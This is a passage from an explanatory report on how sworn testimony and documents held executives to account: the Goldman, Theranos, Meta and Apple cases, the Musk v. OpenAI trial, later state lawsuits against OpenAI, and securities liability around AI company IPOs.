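Levin had more effect as a legislator. He and Senator Jeff Merkley got a clause into the July 2010 financial reform law that bars firms from creating this kind of security and then betting against its buyers. But the clause needed an SEC rule to take effect, and the SEC did not adopt one until November 2023.

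### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company that promised to run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors put in more than $700 million. Starting in October 2015, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, and the SEC opened an investigation.

Holmes testified under oath to SEC staff on 11 July, 13 July and 23 August 2017 (SEC, *Elizabeth Holmes Testimony Videos*, 2023). Like FTC staff, the SEC's investigators question witnesses in private. They also warn witnesses in writing that the agency often shares its files with prosecutors, so anyone who expects a criminal case has good reason to invoke the Fifth Amendment. Holmes did answer questions, but ABC News, which later obtained the recordings, found that she gave some version of "I don't know" more than 600 times.

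The evidence against Elizabeth Holmes was about what she had told investors, most of it unsworn. The SEC alleged that Theranos had claimed it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when its revenue that year was a little over $100,000. It also alleged that investors heard that the US military was using the company's devices in Afghanistan, which was untrue. Investigators could check both claims against contracts and accounts, even if a witness said she did not know the answer.

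The SEC could sue on its own, and it announced a settlement in March 2018, eight months after the first session. Holmes paid $500,000, gave up most of her control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company, without admitting the allegations. Federal prosecutors charged her that June with defrauding investors and patients.

Holmes's trial began in September 2021. Prosecutors could use her sworn answers to the SEC against her as her own statements, but published accounts of the trial focus on other evidence, and it is unclear how much of the SEC recordings jurors heard, if any. The recordings jurors asked to hear again during deliberations came from a December 2013 presentation to prospective investors. In them, Holmes boasted about partnerships with drug companies and possible military contracts, unaware that she was being recorded, according to Fox Business'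 *Jury in Elizabeth Holmes trial hears replay of her boasts*. People often confuse the two sets of recordings. The unsworn set was far more useful to a jury deciding whether she had deceived investors, because it contained what she had told them.

Holmes then chose to testify, and over seven days she mostly defended her record (Liedtke, 2021, *What Elizabeth Holmes had to say at her trial*). But she admitted to the jury that she had personally added the logos of the drug makers Pfizer and Schering-Plough to reports Theranos sent investors, as though those companies had endorsed its technology. She said she wished she had done it differently. Prosecutors had the reports and a Pfizer scientist who said his company had not endorsed the technology, so denying it would probably have gone worse for her.

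On 3 January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud, all for defrauding investors. It acquitted her on the four counts about patients and could not agree on three other counts about investors. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison and perjury up to five, so prosecutors had little to gain by also charging her over her SEC testimony. A judge sentenced her to 11 years and three months, and she entered prison in May 2023, nearly six years after she first testified. An appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2025.

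### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 31 January 2024 at a hearing about the harm that social media does to children. Most people remember his apology to families in the audience, which Fortune (2026) mentioned, but lawyers took more interest in two of his answers. He said that children under 13 are "not allowed" on Instagram, and that Meta did not set its teams the goal of maximising the time people spend on its apps.

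Mark Lanier confronted Zuckerberg with both on 18 February 2026 in a Los Angeles courtroom. Lanier represented a young woman named Kaley, who said she had started using Instagram at ten and it had damaged her mental health. He showed jurors an internal estimate that more than 4 million children below the minimum age were on Instagram, according to the Daily Journal. He also produced an email in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise the time people spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years. Good Morning America (2026) dated the email to 2016, though other accounts put it a year earlier. Zuckerberg accepted that the company used to have such goals but said "we changed that". *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he denied misleading Congress.

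Neither contradiction would make a strong perjury case. "Not allowed" describes a rule, and the rule existed even if millions of children were breaking it. A target from 2015 or 2016 does not disprove a present-tense statement made at the 2024 hearing. Lanier also had a 2022 document in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described keeping people, especially teenagers, engaged as its "primary goal". That is closer in time, but a defence lawyer would point out that a company can want engagement without giving a team a target measured in minutes.

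Lanier had to persuade jurors that Meta had been careless with children, which did not require proving perjury. It helped him if they distrusted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He also asked about internal advice that Zuckerberg should come across as "authentic" and not "robotic", according to the Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). In March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable and awarded $6 million. Jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July but had not yet set out its arguments.

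State attorneys general also relied on sworn evidence, though less on Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress. In New Mexico, whose attorney general accused Meta of misleading the public about dangers to children, jurors watched recorded depositions of Mosseri and Zuckerberg. They ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties the same week as the Los Angeles verdict. A group of states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, three months before the Senate hearing, so their original case cannot have relied on his answers there. That case grew out of an investigation that followed 2021 press reports drawing on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

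The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that Zuckerberg had encouraged growth over child safety, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Mosseri had begun testifying when the parties announced a settlement on 26 August. Zuckerberg was due to testify later, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so the states never questioned him about his Senate answers in front of that jury.

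Meta had stronger reasons to settle than keeping him off the stand. He had already testified in Los Angeles, and the company had lost two trials and faced a theoretical penalty that its own lawyers put at up to $1.4 trillion. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) put the minimum at $12.1 billion. Even the maximum, spread over ten years, would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

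The other terms of the agreement may matter more than the money. Meta accepted daily time limits and a night-time block for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. It also accepted a court order against further false or misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). When the states announced the agreement, it still needed a judge's approval. With that order in force, the states could ask the judge to treat a misleading blog post about teenagers' safety as a breach, without having to prove that anyone lied under oath.

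### Apple

Apple's case shows what a judge can do with an order already in place. Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store, where Apple keeps 30% of most payments for digital goods. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland rejected most of Epic's claims, but in 2021 she ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. The order took effect in January 2024. Apple responded by charging developers 27% on purchases that customers made on outside websites within seven days of following a link, and it showed those customers a full-page warning before the link opened.

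Epic asked the judge to enforce her order, and in May 2024 she heard Apple's witnesses. Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, testified that until 16 January 2024 Apple had not known what fee it would charge. He also said Apple had not studied what developers would pay for other payment services.

Gonzalez Rogers doubted the company's account and ordered it to hand over its internal documents from the time. After further hearings in February 2025, she concluded that Apple had settled on the main parts of its plan, including the 27% fee, in July 2023, and that it had made the comparison Roman had denied. In her ruling of 30 April 2025, she wrote that Roman "outright lied under oath". Apple reprinted the ruling in its *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), a filing to the Supreme Court.

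The judge also blamed Apple for Roman's answers, treating the company as having adopted them because neither it nor its lawyers had corrected them. This precedent is useful to anyone questioning an AI company, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to check a colleague's testimony against the files and correct it. The judge was just as unimpressed by lapses of memory. Apple's communications director had texted a colleague about "Our F***ING STORE" during the first hearings, and later testified that she did not recall doing so.

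A judge's finding that a witness lied is not a conviction. Roman was not on trial himself and had no jury, and a judge can find civil contempt on clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a conviction requires. If prosecutors charged him, his lawyers might argue that he meant the date on which Apple gave its final approval. This would still be the strongest perjury case of the four, because the documents put a date on the decision, whereas Levin's documents did not settle the meaning of a word like "massive".

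Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and immediately banned it from charging any commission on purchases outside the App Store. She also referred Apple and Roman to federal prosecutors for a possible criminal contempt case, according to KSL's *US judge rules Apple violated order to reform App Store*. The US attorney's office in San Francisco declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions* (2025). Nineteen months later, prosecutors appear not to have filed charges, and they have not announced a decision against doing so.

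Unlike a committee, a judge can have a contempt prosecuted even if prosecutors decline the judge's request, because the federal rules of criminal procedure then require the judge to appoint another lawyer to do it. A New York judge appointed one in 2019 to prosecute Steven Donziger, a lawyer who had defied orders in a dispute with the oil company Chevron, and Donziger was found guilty in 2021. Gonzalez Rogers has not publicly made such an appointment, and the rule covers contempt, not perjury as such.

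Apple appealed, and in December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt findings, including that the company had acted in bad faith. The court thought the complete ban on commissions went too far for a civil contempt penalty and told Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider it, but refused Apple's request for a different judge. In August 2026 Apple proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

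The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear part of Apple's case. The question, which the court sets out in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), is whether a judge may hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit" when the order does not mention the conduct. The court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists the argument for 11 January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, expected a ruling by June. Apple could escape the contempt finding if it wins, but the ruling would not settle whether Roman told the truth.

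### Documents and the power to punish

| Case | Who asked the questions | Could they act on the answers? | First penalty on the same subject | Time from the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | A Senate subcommittee | Only by referral or new law | $550 million settlement with the SEC, which had already sued | 11 weeks |
| Theranos | SEC staff | Yes, by bringing a civil case | $500,000 and a ten-year ban for Holmes | 8 months |
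| Meta | A Senate committee, then a plaintiff's lawyer | The committee could not, but the lawyer could ask a jury for damages | $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, under appeal | About 2 years 2 months |
| Apple | Lawyers, in front of the judge who had issued the order | Yes, the judge could act at once | Contempt finding and a ban on the commission, which the appeals court sent back in part | Under a year |

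In these four cases, testimony seems to have mattered most when documents contradicted the witness and either the questioner or a judge in the room could already impose a penalty. Both conditions held in the Apple case, and Roman's answers directly affected the outcome. In the Goldman case there were plenty of documents, but the questioner could only refer the matter to somebody else, and nobody was punished for what was said at the hearing.

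The cases don't fit that comparison neatly. The Justice Department had the power to charge Blankfein, and it had Levin's documents, so his choice of words may have protected him more than the subcommittee's weakness did. Holmes faced an agency with both documents and power, but her sworn answers seem to have contributed little to her conviction, since prosecutors could prove the fraud from what she had told investors. In Los Angeles, Zuckerberg's Senate answers hurt Meta by making him look unreliable, but no one can say how much they contributed to the verdict.

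Documents have a stronger claim than testimony to being essential, since every penalty in the table rested on them and testimony never succeeded alone. But in Apple's case, testimony led the court to the documents. Gonzalez Rogers did not have the internal files when Roman testified. She ordered Apple to produce them because its witnesses' account looked wrong, and the specific date Roman had given made it easy to see that it was.

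These cases can't give a success rate for sworn testimony. They are famous because damaging documents came out, and they leave out the many executives who testified truthfully or whose false answers nobody checked. A fair estimate would have to start with all the executives who testified in some period and track what happened to each of them. The way the cases were chosen also partly explains the pattern, since a case with no documents and no penalty would rarely become well known enough to pick.

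With that caution, the FTC's private questioning of AI executives most resembles the SEC's questioning of Holmes, since either agency can sue over what it learns. A Senate committee that questions Altman in 2027 will be closer to Levin's position, and it too may be able to do no more than write the next law. A judge with an order already in force is in the strongest position. Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the Meta trial and Epic's case, was also the judge in Musk v. OpenAI.

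## What sworn evidence brought out in Musk v. OpenAI

Gonzalez Rogers could punish Apple because Apple had broken an order she had already made. Musk v. OpenAI never reached that stage. Her court heard sworn evidence over three weeks about whether OpenAI's leaders had been honest with donors, colleagues and their own board, but the case ended because Musk had sued too late.

### What Musk wanted

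Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He argued that his gifts created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its intended purpose. He said Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broke that duty and enriched themselves by turning the charity into a business, and that Microsoft helped them by investing $13 billion. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion into OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), though other reports put the figure at $134 billion. He also asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025.

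Musk brought dozens of claims, and the judge chose three to try first. Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial opened on 27 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman defrauded him, but Musk's lawyers still spent much of the trial arguing that Altman lied to other people.

Altman and Brockman were unlikely to avoid testifying. The apex rule could not help them because they were defendants and the dispute depended on what a few founders had told one another in 2017. The Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported that in January the judge refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. Two weeks into the testimony, no decisive document had emerged, and the judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Government,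 *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

### Private notes beside sworn answers

Before a civil trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, including messages never meant for outsiders, in a process called discovery. This let Musk's side question OpenAI's leaders about their own past writing, as Levin had done with Goldman's emails.

The sworn evidence probably hurt Brockman most. He testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, but Musk's lawyers had his private journal, in which he asked himself in 2017, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" In another entry he wrote that he "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". He had to read entries aloud to the jury, according to press reports cited in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). By then his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. The journal was embarrassing, but Brockman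 could have wanted a billion dollars and still cared more about the mission. A prosecutor would therefore find "first priority" no easier to disprove than Blankfein's "massive".

The documents on Altman's candour were more relevant. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He discussed the memo in a deposition, whose transcript was online by November 2025, and on 11 May 2026 he confirmed to the jury that he had written it. According to Bloomberg, he also said he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted.

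Nobody disputes that the memo is genuine, but it records Sutskever's judgement of Altman, and his later conduct makes that judgement harder to interpret. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever signed a letter calling for his return. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Sutskever testified he signed it to save the company from destruction, which explains his reversal but does not withdraw his accusation.

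Much of what discovery produced was unimportant. During his brief dismissal, Altman texted Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad". She replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became a popular joke online.

### The safety review

Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. OpenAI has a deployment safety board that reviews new models before release. In the recorded deposition that jurors watched on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she said "No".

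After speaking to Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, according to a report in The Verge that techyes.pages.dev (2026) reproduced. Kwon is the executive OpenAI later sent to Sydney.

This is far better evidence than a general complaint about honesty, because it concerns a specific statement that Kwon was in a position to contradict. There may also be a document. Florida's lawyers, citing *The New Yorker*, describe what appears to be the same episode and quote the general counsel's reply when a colleague asked about the supposed advice: "ugh … confused where sam got that impression".

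Altman could still have misunderstood what a lawyer told him, in which case he was wrong but not lying. Murati's evidence also doesn't establish whether the model was released without a review. Molo argued that it was, and identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Piedmont Exedra. He put this account to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was an expert witness paid $1,500 an hour, and his answer was based on facts that Molo had asked him to assume.

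Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not present the episode as a safety scandal. She had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and when the board removed him, she pressed its members for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time before answering "not always", according to Dupré.

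### The directors who dismissed Altman

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, also testified in recorded depositions. Toner said the dismissal had no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. She said the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. McCauley listed similar worries and described a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI copied Altman's dishonesty. She said the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

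Some of their concerns involved specific releases. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counted GPT-4's deployment in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so jurors had reason to be careful with her evidence.

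The agreement among these witnesses is evidence, but weaker than it seems. Toner's concerns began with Sutskever, and the board relied on his memo, so the four main critics were partly repeating one another. Some may also be biased against Altman, since Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned and Murati now runs a competing company. But Murati and Sutskever both supported Altman's return, which makes it harder to dismiss them as longtime opponents.

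Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, testified in person, more about priorities than about honesty. She said the company had become more focused on products, and that in 2024 it told her it was dissolving her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. She left when she saw no suitable safety work elsewhere in the company. On cross-examination she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

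### Altman's answers

Altman told Molo that he did not know what his former colleagues had testified but disagreed with it. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that". He did not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

None of these answers is easy to test. Bloomberg, Ortutay and O'Brien, The Mendocino Voice and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describe the cross-examination in general terms, but none reports an answer about the safety board. If Molo did not ask Altman "Did you tell Mira Murati that the legal department had cleared the model?", he missed the question most worth asking. A denial would have contradicted Murati's sworn testimony, and Kwon's messages might have shown who was right.

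Altman gave more definite answers about his financial interests. Molo questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has a stake, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the nuclear fusion company Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. Board minutes and conflict forms could confirm or contradict much of that, although "where appropriate" is open to interpretation.

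Molo also asked Altman whether he could dismiss himself, since Altman runs both the nonprofit foundation and the business it is supposed to supervise. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said he had "no present intent of doing so".

### The evidence against Musk

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk did not object to a for-profit OpenAI as long as he controlled it. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk demanded a majority of the shares and control of a proposed commercial subsidiary. Musk said his control would be temporary, but he would not sign a contract saying so. Altman recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children.

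Altman had an interest in telling the story this way, but Sutskever, who had accused him of lying, supported part of it, saying Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Musk's own correspondence did not help his case either. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, showed jurors a 2017 email in which Musk wrote of a need to "change course" to keep up with the demands of the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

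Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, also attacked the legal basis of the claim, telling the jury that no testimony or document showed that Musk had attached conditions to his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk had initially pledged $1 billion, about 26 times what he gave. Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million after failing to get his way, leaving OpenAI short of cash. Altman said the company needed far more money than donors would provide, and that its foundation was now among the wealthiest charities in the world.

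A lawyer for Microsoft put the value of the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford. In one of the better moments for Musk's side, Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its duty.

Musk's conduct hurt him at least as much as the documents did. Jurors heard that he lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development and had a hot temper, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). He told the court that people must develop advanced AI safely, but he had once called a young OpenAI researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting for warning him that a race could be unsafe. In 2023 he founded xAI as a for-profit company, and in 2025 he led investors who offered $97 billion for the assets of the nonprofit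 he said he was protecting.

Reuters, in an account published by Khaleej Times, reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg reported that she was describing Musk. The Reuters version fits the rest of her testimony better, but only the official recording can settle it.

Musk's testimony revealed an industry practice unrelated to the founders' quarrel. Savitt asked whether xAI had used distillation, a method of training one model on the output of another, with OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally did this. Savitt asked whether that meant yes, and Musk said "Partly". A lawyer's narrow question, asked twice, had led the head of a frontier developer to acknowledge under oath that his company had trained on the output of a rival's models.

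### A verdict about a date

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They had to answer only two of the eight questions on their form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the others.

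The jurors evidently thought Musk had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He first sued in a state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. His lawyers emphasised Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI in 2023, which fell well within the deadline for suing. But OpenAI had created its commercial arm in 2019, and Musk had discussed such an arm with the other founders in 2017.

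The jury was only advisory. Judges usually decide whether to remove a company's officers or make defendants give up their gains, but they may ask a jury for its opinion. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported it. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity or whether Altman had lied to Murati or the board, so the result does not prove that he lied or that he did not.

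Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the outcome a "calendar technicality" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still undecided, so Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal before she deals with them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The appeal would also be difficult because whether somebody sued in time is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overrule trial courts on such questions.

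Because the jury was advisory, its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would instead review the judge's own finding and overturn it only for clear error. The appeals court did not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Altman's investments

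The House Oversight Committee sent its letter about conflicts of interest to Altman on 8 May, while the trial was still under way. Four days earlier, Brockman had disclosed in court that he held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and in Altman's family fund. The committee's chairman, James Comer, cited that disclosure. He also relied on a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, in which Altman had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value.

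Here, testimony from a private lawsuit gave a committee a new fact within days. But Comer asked only for documents and an unsworn briefing, although as a majority-party chairman he was well placed to demand sworn testimony from Altman or Brockman.

Republican state attorneys general raised Altman's investments with the SEC. The SEC can question him under oath in private, as it questioned Holmes, and it has a direct interest because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public. It rarely confirms that it is investigating anyone, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it isn't investigating Altman.

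### The states' lawsuits

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, two weeks after the verdict, under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave dangerous advice, including to children. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

Only about six of the 141 paragraphs of factual allegations in Florida's complaint draw on evidence from Musk's case. They use Brockman's journal, Sutskever's deposition, McCauley's account of a culture of lying and Altman's description of himself as an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Florida's lawyers took all of it from news articles or a transcript posted online. Most of the complaint relies on conversations between users and the chatbot, academic studies, OpenAI's advertisements and lawsuits by bereaved families.

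More surprisingly, the state did not use the most specific sworn evidence about safety. For the supposed legal advice about the safety review, its lawyers cited *The New Yorker*, although Murati's testimony had been in the news for nearly four weeks. In their version, Altman told OpenAI's president that no review was necessary, whereas Murati testified that he told her. They quoted Toner from a 2024 podcast, in which she accused Altman of "outright lying to the board". That is blunter than the phrase reporters quoted from her deposition, though she may have been equally blunt elsewhere in the deposition.

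A complaint only has to allege facts, so it can rely on press reports. To prove those facts, Florida will need admissible evidence. Altman's testimony should be admissible as a defendant's own statement, as it would be in federal court. Murati's deposition may be admissible if she cannot testify. Otherwise, the state can question her again and hold her to her earlier answers.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Chat logs, advertisements and internal records about the product are the obvious evidence for these claims. Testimony about the founders' 2017 quarrel is irrelevant to them, and Murati's account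 could at most help portray OpenAI as careless about its safety rules.

California's suit of 16 November depends even less on the trial. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI* (2026), it concerns the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack happened in July, two months after the verdict, so no witness at the Oakland trial could have described it. California had also declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025.

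### Applying the four tests

The trial compelled answers better than any congressional hearing on AI. Lawyers questioned current and former OpenAI leaders for hours and had documents to check their answers against. But the testimony required a plaintiff with Musk's money and a donor's claim, and an ordinary ChatGPT user worried about safety reviews would have had no such case. It also depended on Musk's refusal to drop the case. He tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial, and a wider settlement would have kept much of the evidence from the public.

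The court also limited testimony to what the claims required. Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell, an AI researcher whom Musk's side called as an expert, from telling jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction. She thought this would prejudice them.

Prosecutors could in principle bring charges over a false answer under the false-declarations statute, but they do not appear to have done so over the trial testimony. Most of the conflict between Altman and his former colleagues is about how to describe his character.

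Nobody has been penalized for the conduct that witnesses described. A win for Musk would not have punished OpenAI for avoiding a safety review, because no law at issue required one. The episode was evidence that the company had strayed from its mission, and the remedy would have been new leaders and money for OpenAI's own foundation.

The litigation's effect on conduct is harder to judge. Altman still runs both the foundation and the business, and their boards were identical except for one person when the trial ended, according to The Mendocino Voice. The verdict gave OpenAI no legal reason to change that. The litigation did have one known effect on behaviour, which probably nobody wanted. Before the trial began, some OpenAI employees had avoided an internal channel for discussing the Helion investment, "worried that what they said about the transaction might wind up in court", according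 to the report that Comer quoted. If employees stop writing things down, the next lawyer to question Altman under oath will have fewer records to check his answers against.

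## Statements to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe itself in a registration statement filed with the SEC, on Form S-1 for most initial public offerings (IPOs). The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors sign the S-1, but they don't swear to it. Investors can sometimes recover money over a false statement in it, even if everyone who signed thought the statement was true.

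O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that OpenAI had sent the SEC a confidential draft in June, a week after Anthropic announced the same step. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it set the price at $83, according to ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026). The shares on offer were worth about $68 billion at that price. The whole company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*.

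OpenAI has not published an S-1. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

### Liability without proof of a lie

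Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets anyone who bought shares issued under a registration statement sue if, when the statement took effect, it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor. The buyer does not have to prove that anybody meant to deceive. In Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". If a registration statement included a safety team's miscount of its tests, and the number mattered to investors, the company could owe them money.

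Underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), directors and the executives who signed the statement can also be liable. They have a defence, called diligence, if they can prove that they investigated with reasonable care and had good grounds to believe the statement. After the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002 with fraudulent accounts, the banks that had sold its bonds paid about $6 billion to settle investors' claims. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Each had a financial reason to ask for evidence before the sale, but outsiders cannot tell how closely they looked at safety testing.

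Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, can apply to an interview, a blog post or an answer at a hearing, and to private companies as well as listed ones. But investors who sue under it must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness. They must also prove that they relied on the statement and that its falsity caused their loss. Under Tellabs v. Makor (2007), their complaint must allege facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.

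Under a 1995 statute, investors who sue a company usually can't get its documents until a judge has ruled that the complaint is good enough. They have to find their facts elsewhere, often from former employees. A public deposition like Murati's can help because their lawyers can quote it in the complaint.

The third law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. For each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they have evaluated the controls for bringing important information to them. A second certificate mainly covers the company's finances, and wilfully signing a false one carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the usual maximum for perjury.

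Companies file neither certificate with an S-1. Anthropic's executives will probably first sign them with the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. After that, Amodei will be less protected if he truly never heard about a failed test, because he will have vouched for the system that was supposed to tell him. Prosecutors could still fail to convict, as they did with Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Act, whom a jury acquitted in 2005.

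### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review a filing and ask questions, but they do not visit the company to check whether its tests took place.

Risk factors, the section where a company lists what could go wrong, fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that a serious incident at another developer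 could hurt its business.

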